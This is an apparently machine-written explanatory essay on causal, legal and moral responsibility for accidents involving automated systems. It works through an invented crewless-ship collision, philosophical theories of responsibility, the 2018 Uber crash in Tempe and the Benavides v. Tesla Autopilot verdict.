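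A simpler test is whether the crash would have happened without the supposed cause, but this gives the wrong answer when there is more than one sufficient cause. Suppose the car's camera was dirty and its software had a bug, and either alone would have hidden the lorry. Removing just one of them would not have prevented the crash, so neither was a cause by the simpler test. Both were causes by the necessary-element test, because each belongs to a set of conditions that would have been enough for the crash without the other.

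The test can still classify a symptom as a cause. If a wiring fault disables the brakes and also switches on a warning light, the light may seem to belong to a set of conditions that guarantees brake failure, even though it didn't affect the brakes. Porter and colleagues accept that such cases probably need a more sophisticated theory, such as one based on whether changing the light would have changed the brakes.

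Their threshold for causal responsibility is also deliberately low. An actor needs only to have been *a* cause, so the team that designed the software and the lorry driver who stopped in the lane are both causally responsible. This avoids an argument about which cause mattered most, but a court or an employer can learn very little from causal responsibility alone about what to do next.

### A crewless ship

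Porter and colleagues test the framework on an invented accident. An operator on shore is controlling a crewless cargo ship. The operator sees that it is going to collide with a crewed ship, but the connection fails before the operator can change its course. The crewless ship detects the failure and switches to its own collision-avoidance system. It is raining heavily, and salt has built up on the poorly maintained camera lenses, so the system can't classify the other ship in time and does not turn. The other ship's crew expect it to follow the rules for avoiding collisions. When they realise that it won't, it is too late to get out of the way, and several of them die.

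| Actor | Part in the collision | Role | Liability for the deaths | Moral responsibility for the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision-avoidance system | Did not classify the other ship or turn | Task only | None | None |
| Remote operator | Sent no command once the link had failed | Legal duty | Possible | Not for the missing command; perhaps for raising no alarm |
| Communications provider | Did not keep the link working | Legal duty | Possible | Open |
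| Ship's owner | Did not keep the cameras clean | Legal duty | Possible | Plausible |
| Ship's manufacturer | Judged the system safe to install | Legal duty | Yes, in the story | Plausible |
| Sensor manufacturer | May have overlooked the effects of salt water | Legal duty | Possible | Open |
| Developer of the system | May have prepared it badly for such conditions | Legal duty | Possible | Open |

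The remote operator is most like the motorway driver. Sending commands was part of the operator's job, and the missing command contributed to the collision, but the operator could not have sent it. The omission is therefore not attributable to the operator, who can't be accountable for it either. If the operator could have warned the other crew and didn't, that is a different omission, and it might be blameworthy. Porter and colleagues insist on naming the occurrence, which is useful here because "the operator was responsible for the collision" does not distinguish between the two omissions.

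The owner has a weaker excuse. Rain and salt are ordinary at sea, so the owner could probably have foreseen that dirty cameras would make a collision more likely whenever the ship was steering itself. The manufacturer's case is harder to judge. Its system learned to classify obstacles from examples, without complete instructions, and was bound to get some unusual cases wrong. The manufacturer presumably knew this in general, but Porter and colleagues leave open whether it could have foreseen that the weakness was serious enough to kill people.

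In their story, the victims' lawyer wins a claim against the manufacturer. They point out that tracing a failure of the collision-avoidance system to a person or company may be extremely complicated, so a claimant may prefer to sue over the cameras. Who pays may therefore depend on which mistake is easiest to prove, as well as on who made the worst one.

### What follows from what

Something can cause an accident without being to blame for it. A storm can cause a shipwreck, and the collision-avoidance system helped to cause the deaths. But many readers take the word "cause" to imply blame or liability, so in 2022 NHS England, which runs England's health service, told people investigating patient safety incidents to avoid it altogether. Porter and colleagues think this worry can go too far, because investigators can look for causes without accusing anybody if they remember that causing harm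 is only one condition for blame. They are right about the logic, but the distinction may not comfort a nurse who reads that she "caused" an overdose.

Moral blame requires causation in this framework, because accountability for an outcome requires attributability, which requires having been a cause. These requirements are most useful for ruling out accountability, since an actor who did not cause an outcome, or had no practical choice about it, is not accountable for it.

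Legal liability is different. Porter and colleagues list causation as a necessary condition for it, which is true of the negligence claims they analyse but not of liability in general. They mention vicarious liability, such as an employer's for its employees, separately. According to Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *What's my role?*, someone can be vicariously responsible without having contributed causally. The harbour board that employed the crane driver in the *Mersey Docks* case had to pay because it was his employer, and nobody had to show that the board itself had done anything to cause the injury. (By the low threshold of the necessary-element test, sending him to the dock might have counted as a cause anyway, but his employer's liability did not depend on it.)

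Someone can also fail in a duty without causing harm, or fulfil it and still not prevent harm. If the ship's owner neglects the cameras for a year and nothing happens, the owner has still failed in a duty. But people may die even if the owner cleans the cameras every morning as the duty requires, because a freak wave could later cover them in salt. Establishing whose job it was to prevent an accident is therefore only the first step in deciding whether anyone is liable or to blame.

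Porter and colleagues say that liability can arise only once harm has occurred. This fits compensation claims but is too narrow for criminal law. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, for example, makes it an offence to use an uncontrolled vehicle even if nobody is hurt. The neglectful owner might likewise face prosecution for an unsafe ship before any collision.

### Being the author, giving an answer, taking the blame

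Suppose the motorway driver had seen the lorry, swerved to avoid it and scraped a parked van on the hard shoulder. The damage is attributable to the driver, who chose to swerve and could foresee the result. The driver isn't accountable for it in Watson's sense, because swerving to save a life did not fall short of any standard of care. Actions are often attributable to people who aren't accountable for them in this sense, including good deeds as well as excusable damage.

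The philosopher David Shoemaker argues in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011) that two categories of responsibility are not enough and that a complete theory needs all three conceptions in the title. According to a review of his later book, *Responsibility from the Margins*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, people assess someone's character under attributability, their judgement under answerability, and their regard for others under accountability.

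A driver can be responsible in one of these senses and not in another. A considerate driver might read the manual, learn that the car may miss stationary vehicles, and still decide that the motorway is clear enough to look down at a map for a few seconds. The decision shows bad judgement, so the driver has to answer for it, but it may show little about the driver's character and need not show contempt for other people. A driver who knew the danger and thought that other road users could look after themselves would have shown a lack of regard as well.

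Angela Smith (2012) rejected the three-way division in a reply to Shoemaker and defended a unified account. Her account is simpler, and the three assessments probably coincide in ordinary cases of careless driving. Shoemaker's distinctions are most useful for people who have some of the relevant abilities but lack others, and his book is about such people.

The terms also overlap confusingly. Porter and colleagues say that if an outcome is attributable to someone, it is reasonable to ask that person for their reasons. Shoemaker places questions about how well someone judged their reasons under answerability. A company that writes "the engineer is answerable" into a policy should therefore say whether it wants an explanation from the engineer or intends to punish them.

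Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, argues that the basic kind of responsibility is an ability to account for oneself by offering a justification or an excuse. Gardner agrees with the philosopher J.R. Lucas that traditional accounts, including Hart's, concentrate too much on blame. A justification gives good reasons for the act, while an excuse admits that the act was unjustified but gives good reasons for the state of mind behind it, such as fear or confusion. Someone who is shoved into a bystander can usually offer neither, because a person falling in this way is not acting for reasons. The motorway driver who says "I trusted the car because it had always braked before" is offering an excuse, and so is accepting responsibility in Gardner's sense while trying to escape blame.

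Porter and colleagues require that the actor could practically have chosen not to be a cause. Taken literally, this condition would excuse Jones in Frankfurt's example, because Black would have stopped him from choosing anything else. But their example of someone who lacks a practical choice is a person acting under duress, which suggests that they have ordinary pressure in mind, not hidden interveners. The condition works well for the remote operator, but it would need rewording to satisfy philosophers who think that guidance control is enough.

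### Responsible to whom, and responsible as a virtue

"A is responsible for O" omits the people to whom A is responsible. Macnamara, in *Holding others responsible*, cites Watson's observation that responsibility is a three-part relation in which someone is responsible *to* others *for* something. Porter and colleagues leave the "to" implicit. A duty of care, for instance, is a duty to the people whom one's actions may affect. This can matter a good deal in practice, because an engineer working on the crewless ship might report to a manager who wants it delivered on time but owe a duty of care to sailors neither of them will ever meet.

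The Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI treats responsibility as a relationship rather than a property of a person or a system, as Devitt reports in a chapter on AI in war. Researchers in a British government-funded programme on autonomous systems drew it up in July 2023, according to RAi UK's *Edinburgh declaration on responsibility for responsible AI*. They came from fields including computer science, robotics, philosophy and law. The declaration also lists five senses of responsibility: causal, moral, legal, role and virtue. It pairs the last with the question "How trustworthy is this person or organisation".

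Hart also uses this sense in his story, where he says that the captain behaved irresponsibly and was not a responsible person. He explained it through role responsibility, as a disposition to take one's duties seriously. Boxer objects that this sense is too different from role responsibility to belong under it. The opposite of being responsible for the ship is not being responsible for it, but the opposite of being a responsible captain is being an irresponsible one. Only someone who has duties can be irresponsible about them, so the drunken captain was both responsible for his passengers and irresponsible.

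Porter and colleagues do not include virtue among their four senses of responsibility, but they connect it with how people carry out their duties. They cite Jessica Nihlén Fahlquist's point that others usually define and assign a role, whereas people take on responsibility as a virtue voluntarily and without such clear limits. The ship owner's contract may require weekly camera checks, but a responsible owner would also order one after a storm. "Responsible AI" is easiest to understand in this sense, as a description of the people who make and use a system. A company could deserve that description and still be liable if its ship sinks another ship.

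### Tasks without duties

Engineers often say things like "the camera module is responsible for detecting obstacles", meaning that somebody has assigned the module that task. Porter and colleagues call this task responsibility and treat it as one kind of role responsibility, alongside legal and moral duties. In their account, machines can have tasks and be causes, but they can't have duties, liability or moral responsibility.

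Their legal reason is that no legal system treats AI systems as legal persons, though whether any should is a separate debate. Their moral reason is that such systems don't act voluntarily, because they "cannot choose not to act as they do". This second reason is open to dispute, since compatibilists hold people responsible even for choices determined by earlier causes. Others give different reasons, such as that AI systems lack consciousness, understanding or the capacity to act for reasons of their own. Gardner's account suggests a similar reason in the case of a car that keeps its lane. The data log can show why the car did not brake, but only by identifying a cause, just as a gust of wind might be the cause of somebody's fall.

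Unlike machines, institutions are legal persons, and Porter and colleagues treat them as capable of moral duties because their members can make choices. If the camera module misses the lorry, it has failed at its task but breached no duty. Any breach belongs to the people or companies who gave it the task, tested it, sold it or relied on it. The sentence "Responsibility for detecting obstacles passes to the vehicle" is harmless in a design document, but in a defence to a lawsuit it could suggest that the company's duties had passed to a machine that cannot have any.

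### Finding the gaps before an accident

If only people and institutions can have duties, somebody has to check that each safety task belongs to an actor who can perform it. Ryan and colleagues do this with diagrams of the people, institutions and AI systems involved, what each has to do, and the resources that pass between them, such as data or warnings. Lines show who is responsible for what and in which sense, who uses what, and who is subordinate to whom.

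In their simplest example, an AI system's task is to watch for pedestrians and give a warning, and a safety driver's task is to intervene. If the warning is late, the driver will probably intervene late too, and after a collision people may blame the driver, although the delay began with the system. Analysts can trace the problem further back by including the people who designed the system or supplied its training data.

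To find such problems methodically, Ryan and colleagues apply a list of guidewords to each activity, a technique they adapted from safety studies of industrial processes. On the motorway, the guidewords might prompt these questions:

- Insufficient: does the driver watch the road, but not closely enough?
- Misassigned: is the manufacturer relying on drivers to notice faults that only an engineer could detect?
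- Overloaded: must the driver watch the road, the dashboard and the navigation screen together?
- Duplicated or conflicting: could the driver and the car steer in different directions?
- Missing: has anyone got the job of detecting stationary vehicles?
- Early, late or out of order: could a warning come after the last moment for braking?
- Incorrect: might the driver press the wrong pedal?

Leveson asks similar questions about control actions in STPA. Ryan and colleagues extend these questions by asking who holds each job, including jobs that people did years before the journey.

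They first tried the method on a real accident, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The car's software kept reclassifying the pedestrian, a woman pushing a bicycle, and lost the record of her path each time, so it could not predict where she was going. The safety driver was distracted. The diagram links Uber's poor risk analysis, through the car's performance, to a late warning and then to the driver's late intervention.

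One of Ryan and colleagues' judgements about Uber seems too generous. They treat its poor risk analysis as a cause of the accident but hesitate to call it morally attributable to the company, because there was great pressure to deliver and staff felt discouraged from raising safety concerns. That may help to excuse individual employees, but it is a weak excuse for a company that could have changed its own deadlines and how it treated its staff. Ryan and colleagues acknowledge that such judgements may be highly subjective and that their method needs firmer criteria for them.

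Their second example is software they are still developing, which predicts whether a patient with type 2 diabetes has a high or low risk of complications, such as a heart attack, within six months. A clinician sees the prediction during a consultation and can reject it. Using the guidewords, they found that the software tools used to build the predictor might contain bugs, and that somebody needed to be assigned to check the tools. They also proposed that the developer check the training data for missing or badly distributed values.

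For wrong or conflicting predictions, the proposed safeguard was usually the clinician, who would discuss the case with the patient and rely on professional expertise. Ryan and colleagues noticed that these extra tasks might overload the clinician and lengthen consultations. A tool meant to give doctors a second opinion could also make them responsible for more, including errors that began in a database they had never seen.

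## How do criminal, civil and moral responsibility differ for the same crash?

Ryan and colleagues tested their method on a crash that several official bodies have also judged. Just before 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car with its own driving software, and an employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat at the wheel to supervise it. Over the next five years, safety investigators named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause, one prosecutor cleared Uber of any crime, another charged Vasquez, and a judge sentenced her to probation. Uber also settled with Herzberg's family. These outcomes can all be right, even though they seem to place responsibility in different places, because each concerns a different question.

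### The last six seconds

The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The NTSB reconstructed the car's approach from the software's records and footage from a camera that Uber had pointed at the driver's seat.

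| Seconds before impact | Speed | The software | The operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 71 km/h | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | 71 km/h | Detects her by radar, about 107 metres ahead, and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | 72 km/h | Reclassifies her as an unknown object that is standing still | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 72 km/h | Switches between "vehicle" and unknown object, and never predicts that she will enter the car's lane | Looking down |
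| 2.6 | 72 km/h | Classifies her as a bicycle, soon predicted to travel along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | 70 km/h | Finds an unknown object partly in its lane and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | 70 km/h | Finds a bicycle fully in its path, with no room left to steer around it, and begins a one-second pause before any emergency braking | Looks up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | 65 km/h | Ends the pause, sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
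| 0.02 | 63 km/h | Disengages | Turns the steering wheel |

Vasquez first braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The software could not allow for a pedestrian intending to cross outside a crosswalk. Uber trained its operators to watch for such pedestrians, so it knew that people crossed this way. Operators told the NTSB that they encountered them routinely. Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

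Uber deliberately built in the one-second pause because it worried that the software would brake violently for hazards that weren't there. Whenever a situation required braking harder than 7 m/s², the software waited while it checked the hazard and gave the operator a chance to act. It did not alert the operator when the pause began. If hard braking could no longer prevent a collision when the pause ended, the software would not brake hard just to make the collision less severe.

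Braking at 7 m/s² as soon as the software recognised the emergency would have reduced the impact speed from 63 km/h to roughly 28 km/h. But the software could also increase its braking by only 5 m/s² each second. With that limit, the car would still have hit at about 56 km/h, so removing the pause alone would have reduced the impact speed by only about 7 km/h.

The Volvo also came with its own collision warning and emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two sets of radar used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. With its standard system, the car avoided her in 17 and slowed to below 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British laboratory, repeated the situation on a test track with a dummy and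 also found that a standard car either stopped in time or slowed a great deal.

Vasquez's phone account was streaming a television show throughout the journey. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the console, and glanced down 23 times in the last three minutes. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. It calculated that a driver coming out of a bend 74 metres before the impact had 1.9 seconds before having to brake as hard as possible. This seems cautious, because at the braking rate police measured on that road, the car needed about 22 metres to stop, which leaves about 2.6 seconds. That is close to the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds in the studies Liang and colleagues reviewed, but Uber's operators were supposed to keep a foot above the brake. An attentive operator would probably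 have prevented the death.

### The probable cause

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the software because her phone distracted her. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, its ineffective oversight of operators and its lack of measures against "automation complacency", the tendency to stop checking a system that rarely fails. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

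All of these could be called causes under the necessary-element test. Separating a probable cause from contributing factors adds a judgement about which failure was most important, and a reader can easily mistake that for a judgement about who was most to blame. The NTSB says it assigns no fault or blame, and federal law bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil claims for damages. "Probable cause" is also the American term for the grounds police need to arrest or search somebody. The NTSB uses it in that sense when it records that a police expert found no probable cause to test Vasquez's blood for drugs.

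The NTSB's recommendations fit its purpose better than its statement of probable cause does. It made six, addressed to the federal road safety regulator, the state of Arizona, an association of vehicle licensing officials and Uber, and none was about Vasquez. Telling one operator to put her phone away would have done little to protect other pedestrians, whereas a requirement to monitor operators' attention might do a good deal. Most of the investigation's analysis is about how Uber and the government managed the testing, although someone who read only the probable cause would think it was mainly about an employee.

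### Degrees of fault

A prosecutor, by contrast, has to show that a particular person committed a particular offence, usually with a particular state of mind. The Arizona Legislature's *13-105. Definitions* distinguishes four such states, which lawyers elsewhere also use with small variations. The table below adds ordinary negligence and strict liability. The operators and companies in the last column are imaginary.

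| Degree of fault | Meaning | What it might have looked like in Tempe |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | Aiming to cause the result | An operator lets the car hit someone because she wants to hurt them |
| Knowledge | Being aware of what one is doing, or that a relevant circumstance exists | An operator sees that the car is about to hit someone and leaves it alone |
| Recklessness | Being aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and consciously disregarding it | An operator realises that she could miss a pedestrian and watches the show anyway |
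| Criminal negligence | Failing to perceive such a risk | An operator watches the show without its occurring to her that anyone could be in danger |
| Ordinary negligence | Failing to take reasonable care | An operator looks at the dashboard tablet for a little too long |
| Strict liability | No fault required | A company sells a sensor with a hidden defect, despite having tested it carefully |

Recklessness and criminal negligence both require a "gross deviation" from how a reasonable person would behave. The difference between them is whether the person noticed the risk. Ordinary negligence requires no gross deviation, so a lapse can be bad enough for an order to pay damages but not for a conviction. (One well-known test of reasonable care compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it could be expected to prevent.)

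FindLaw's *§ 13-202. Construction* gives the Arizona rule that a criminal offence is one of strict liability if its definition mentions no state of mind, unless the conduct it forbids necessarily involves one. Under the same rule, higher degrees of fault include the lower ones, so someone who acts recklessly also meets a requirement of criminal negligence.

### Prosecuting the operator

Prosecutors in Maricopa County charged Vasquez with negligent homicide on 27 August 2020, more than two years after the crash, and she pleaded not guilty, according to an Associated Press report on CKOM. *13-1102 Negligent homicide; classification* (Justia, 2010) defines the offence as causing a death with criminal negligence. County Attorney Allister Adel said in a statement carried by KTAR, a Phoenix broadcaster, that people who get behind the wheel have a responsibility to control and operate the vehicle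 safely.

In the statement, Adel treats Vasquez as an ordinary distracted driver, while the NTSB says that Uber's software was controlling the car. Both can be true, because Adel was describing a duty and the NTSB was describing what operated the steering and pedals. Vasquez had that duty even when she wasn't steering, because Uber employed her to watch the road and take over in an emergency. A British user-in-charge, by contrast, will have immunity from many driving offences because nobody expects them to watch the road.

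On 28 July 2023, before any trial, Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (NHPR, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, 2023). The court could later reduce the offence from a felony to a misdemeanour if she completed her probation.

Vasquez pleaded guilty to a lesser offence than the original charge, but one that involves a worse state of mind. FindLaw's *§ 13-1201. Endangerment; classification* defines endangerment as "recklessly endangering another person with a substantial risk of imminent death or physical injury", and recklessness means being aware of the risk. Endangerment is the lesser offence because it does not require anyone to die. In effect, the state gave up trying to prove that Vasquez was guilty of killing Herzberg.

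A plea is also a bargain, so it is a poor guide to what a jury would have decided. Vasquez's lawyers said that she had been looking at a messaging program for Uber employees on a work phone on her knee, while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. The NTSB reported that she had put her personal phone in the console before setting off and kept looking at it. Because of the plea, no court had to choose between the two accounts.

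Prosecutors have also charged drivers who were using supervised automation in ordinary cars. In December 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot, a Level 2 system, ran a red light in California and hit another car, killing two people. Prosecutors charged the driver with vehicular manslaughter in 2022, in what NHPR reports was believed to be the first felony case against a driver using such a system. The driver pleaded no contest and received probation. In both cases, only the driver faced criminal charges, although someone else had designed the system.

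### Why nobody prosecuted Uber

Maricopa County's prosecutors had worked with Uber before, so they sent the case to Sheila Polk, the County Attorney of neighbouring Yavapai County. Polk (2019) concluded that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. She gave no reasons, but she recommended that an expert examine the collision video, which she thought probably misrepresented what the person in the driver's seat could have seen.

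Arizona can convict companies because its criminal code counts a corporation as a "person" where the context requires it. The Arizona Attorney General (2010) announced that an appeals court had upheld the conviction of a water company, Far West Water & Sewer, for negligent homicide and other offences after two men died in a sewer tank. The company's president was also convicted of negligent homicide over the same incident, and lost his appeal in *State v. Weidman*. The company's guilt did not reduce his, because criminal courts don't divide guilt for a homicide between defendants by percentage.

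Proving that a company committed a crime is harder than proving that an employee did. Counsel Stack's *Arizona § 13-305* gives part of the state's rule. An employee's conduct on the company's behalf can make the company guilty of a minor offence, or of an offence whose definition specifically covers companies. For other felonies, prosecutors generally must show that the company failed to perform a specific legal duty, or that its directors or senior managers took part in the conduct or recklessly tolerated it. Uber's rules prohibited watching television at the wheel, so prosecutors would have needed evidence that senior people knew how often operators broke the rules.

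There was some evidence of this kind. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, retrained nine and dismissed nine. But supervisors told the NTSB that they rarely looked at the videos from the cars' inward-facing cameras, and investigators found no sign that anyone had checked Vasquez's. An Uber lawyer could have answered that the company did not tolerate phone use, since it dismissed people for it. A jury might well have agreed, or at least had a reasonable doubt. Polk's conclusion is therefore defensible, but a public explanation would have been useful, particularly as the NTSB published its criticisms of Uber's safety culture eight months later.

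In some countries the company could not have been prosecuted. German law allows administrative fines on companies but not criminal punishment, as Gless, Silverman and Weigend explain in *If Robots Cause Harm, Who Is to Blame?* (2016). German opponents of corporate punishment argue that a company can't act or understand that it has done wrong. Gless and colleagues think robots are unsuitable for punishment for much the same reasons.

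Gless and colleagues worry mainly about the people who could still be held liable. Anyone who releases a self-teaching machine among the public can foresee that it might do something harmful, and this alone could be enough for a finding of negligence. Because many robots do more good than harm, they would limit operators' criminal liability to cases where the operator neglected reasonable measures to control the risk. This would protect an attentive operator surprised by the software, but it would not have protected Vasquez, who neglected the most important measure available to her.

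A similar concern arises for the people who write the software. *Human–Robot Interactions and Substantive Law* (Gless and Whalen-Bridge, 2024) discusses whether exposing people to a somewhat unpredictable robot should by itself count as criminal negligence. It suggests that this might be reasonable while such robots are new, but that licensing and compensation would be better in the long run. Thomas Weigend's chapter in the same book proposes punishing the company for harm that prosecutors can't trace to any individual, provided that somebody acting for the company was at least negligent in designing, programming or controlling the robot. Under that rule, Uber's decision to switch off the Volvo's emergency braking would have been a natural place for a prosecutor to start.

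### The civil claim that never reached a jury

Uber settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash, according to Fortune (2019). A settlement ends a claim without deciding whether anyone was at fault. Companies may settle to avoid legal costs or publicity, so the settlement is only weak evidence that Uber would have lost.

If the family had sued, they would have had an easier task than the prosecutors. They could have argued that Uber itself was negligent, for example by cutting the crew of each car from two people to one about five months before the crash. They could also have argued that Vasquez was negligent and that Uber, as her employer, was liable for her negligence. For either claim, they would not have had to prove a gross deviation from reasonable care or show that senior managers recklessly tolerated the conduct.

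They would also have faced the lower civil standard of proof, more likely than not. If jurors had thought it 70% likely that Vasquez was watching the show and 30% likely that she was reading work messages, a civil claim that depended on her watching the show would succeed, but a prosecution that depended on it should fail. The same jurors would be right in both cases on the same evidence, so an acquittal does not show that a later civil judgment against the same person is mistaken.

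The jury would then have had to divide the fault. Under the Arizona Legislature's *12-2506. Joint and several liability abolished*, a defendant usually pays only for its own share of the fault. Under the older rule of joint and several liability, a claimant could collect the full damages from any one of the people responsible, leaving them to settle their shares among themselves. The jury counts the fault of everyone who contributed to the injury, which can include people nobody has sued, as Pelander confirms in *Cramer v. Starr*.

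Suppose the family's loss was worth $10 million and the jury divided the fault like this:

| | Share of fault | Share of the loss | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | 50% | $5 million | Uber |
| Vasquez | 25% | $2.5 million | Uber can be made to pay, as her employer |
| Herzberg | 20% | $2 million | Her family, whose damages fall by this amount |
| State of Arizona | 5% | $0.5 million | Her family, unless they also sue the state and win |

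These percentages are invented, but a real jury's would also have to add up to 100, so Uber's lawyers could have reduced the damages it owed by persuading the jury that Herzberg or the state had been more careless. They could have pointed to the signs directing pedestrians to the crosswalk. The family's lawyers could have pointed to a brick pattern across the median that looked like a path, which the city replaced with rocks after the crash. In the criminal case, showing that Herzberg had been careless would not have reduced the charge against Vasquez in proportion to Herzberg's share of the fault.

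The Arizona Supreme Court held in *State Farm Insurance Co. v. Premier Manufacturing Systems, Inc.* that liability is divided by percentage even when it is strict, as when a manufacturer is liable for a defective product without being at fault. A jury may therefore have to compare a careless driver with a careful manufacturer whose product was defective. Carelessness and product defects have no common unit of measurement, so two sensible juries could easily arrive at different percentages.

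### Blaming the operator and the company

At Vasquez's sentencing, both lawyers made largely moral arguments about what the sentence should be. The prosecutor, Tiffany Brady, told the judge that "the defendant had one job and one job only," which was to watch the road. "It was not a question of if but when it was going to happen," answered Vasquez's lawyer, Albert Jaynes Morrison, who argued that Uber should not have put her in the car without a second employee.

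Morrison had good support from the research on vigilance and automation complacency. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times with the software driving. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, thought this explained why she felt free to look away. It is doubtful whether her role was achievable, in Porter and colleagues' terms, since few people could watch an uneventful road alone for hours without their attention wandering.

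This excuse works much better for wandering attention than for watching television. According to the NTSB, Vasquez put the phone in the console about 15 minutes before driving, and the show began a few minutes before the car reached a public road, so that evening's uneventful driving had not yet lulled her. She also knew that Uber forbade phones. Even Zimmerman and Rosen, who excuse most ignorance, would probably blame her for not seeing Herzberg, because she failed to see her while doing something she knew was wrong, and because of it. If Vasquez was instead reading her employer's messages, as her lawyers say, she would be less blameworthy, because she was at least trying to do her job.

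The case against Uber doesn't depend on which account is true. The company had no safety division, and its head of operations doubled as safety manager without any background in safety. It removed the second operator from each car partly so that it could run more cars. When testing resumed in December 2018, each car again had two people in it, a camera alerted the operator if they looked away for several seconds, and the Volvo's emergency braking stayed on. Engineers had resolved the conflict between the radars by changing the frequency of Uber's own. Uber could evidently have taken these precautions before the crash, and it could have foreseen that someone would eventually cross the road in front of a distracted operator.

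Brady and Morrison could both be right, because moral blame is not a fixed amount to be divided among people. Uber could deserve more blame than anyone first thought without Vasquez deserving less. Particular facts about her situation may reduce her blame, such as how hard the job was or whether a manager had encouraged her to check messages. Still, people often talk as though more blame for one party meant less for another, which can suit whichever party is further from the accident. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls an operator who absorbs the blame for a whole system's failure a "moral crumple zone".

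Legal responsibility can depend on luck. The other 18 operators whom Uber caught with their phones may have taken risks as large as Vasquez's, but nobody walked in front of their cars. Nine of them got extra training. If blame depends only on people's choices and knowledge, those operators could be as blameworthy as she is. But negligent homicide and wrongful death claims both require a death. Endangerment is closer to the moral view that luck should not matter, because it punishes taking the risk.

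The table below compares the three kinds of judgement. The criminal and civil entries describe Arizona law unless otherwise noted.

| | Criminal | Civil | Moral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault required | Usually criminal negligence or worse; none for some minor offences | Ordinary negligence; none for defective products | Disputed, but usually something the person could have avoided and foreseen |
| Standard of proof | Beyond reasonable doubt | More likely than not | No fixed standard |
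| Who can be responsible | People and companies | People, companies and public bodies, including employers for their employees | People and, more controversially, companies |
| Must shares total 100%? | No | Yes | No |
| Consequence | Prison, probation, a fine, a criminal record | Usually money | Blame, a demand for reasons, an apology |
| Result in Tempe | Probation for Vasquez, no charge against Uber | A settlement by Uber | Still open to argument |

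### A jury divides the fault: *Benavides v. Tesla*

No jury had to decide a case over the Tempe crash, but a jury in Miami decided one over a crash in Key Largo, Florida. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 100 km/h and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo were standing next to the SUV. She died and he was badly injured.

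In August 2025 the jurors found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. They awarded $19.5 million in compensation to Benavides's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo, and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The two compensation awards cover only Tesla's third of the loss, which totaled about $129 million. McGee's share was about $86 million, and he had settled with the claimants separately.

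The jury thought McGee twice as responsible as Tesla, but Tesla owes nearly three times his share of the loss because of punitive damages, which a civil court can add to punish a defendant and deter others. These damages make a civil case somewhat like a criminal one. To win them in Florida, claimants have to prove intentional misconduct or gross negligence by "clear and convincing" evidence, a standard between the usual civil and criminal ones. Tesla faced no criminal charge, but punitive damages make up more than four-fifths of what it owes.

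Gadget Review's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243M Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash Case* reports that Tesla refused to settle for $60 million and later argued that the verdict "defies common sense" and that a carmaker can't be responsible for a reckless driver. McGee was certainly reckless or close to it. But the argument assumes that one person's recklessness leaves no one else responsible, and comparative fault exists because this is often false. If a manufacturer sells a car with a system that encourages drivers to look away, a driver who looks away is part of the danger the claimants are complaining about. The claimants' lawyers said that Tesla had misrepresented what Autopilot could do. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict, finding that the evidence "more than supported" it.

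Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, and several organisations filed briefs supporting it on 9 July 2026. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) objects that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to punish and that the jury found the driver primarily responsible. The first objection is a proper subject for an appeal, but the second is weak because punitive damages depend on how badly the defendant behaved, and a company with a third of the fault may have behaved very badly. A bank's security guard who deliberately leaves the door open for robbers might be assigned a small share of the fault compared with theirs and still deserve punishment.

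The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) also argues that the verdict would expand product liability by requiring carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. Its page lists the appeal as pending. If the court accepts this argument, comparing Tesla's system with a safer design might no longer be enough to hold the company liable, however distracted its customers are known to be. That would help manufacturers considerably, because standard practice in a young industry may not be very safe.

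Florida, Alabama and Georgia also support Tesla. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, they want the court to throw out the judgment or, failing that, limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. The effect of that limit depends on which compensation figure the court multiplies. If it uses Tesla's own $42.6 million share, the limit is about $128 million, which would cut the award by $72 million. If it uses the whole loss, the limit is $387 million and would change nothing. The percentage of fault that the jury assigned to Tesla could therefore affect its punishment as well as its share of the compensation, although that percentage was never meant to measure how much punishment a company deserves.

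### A foot on the accelerator

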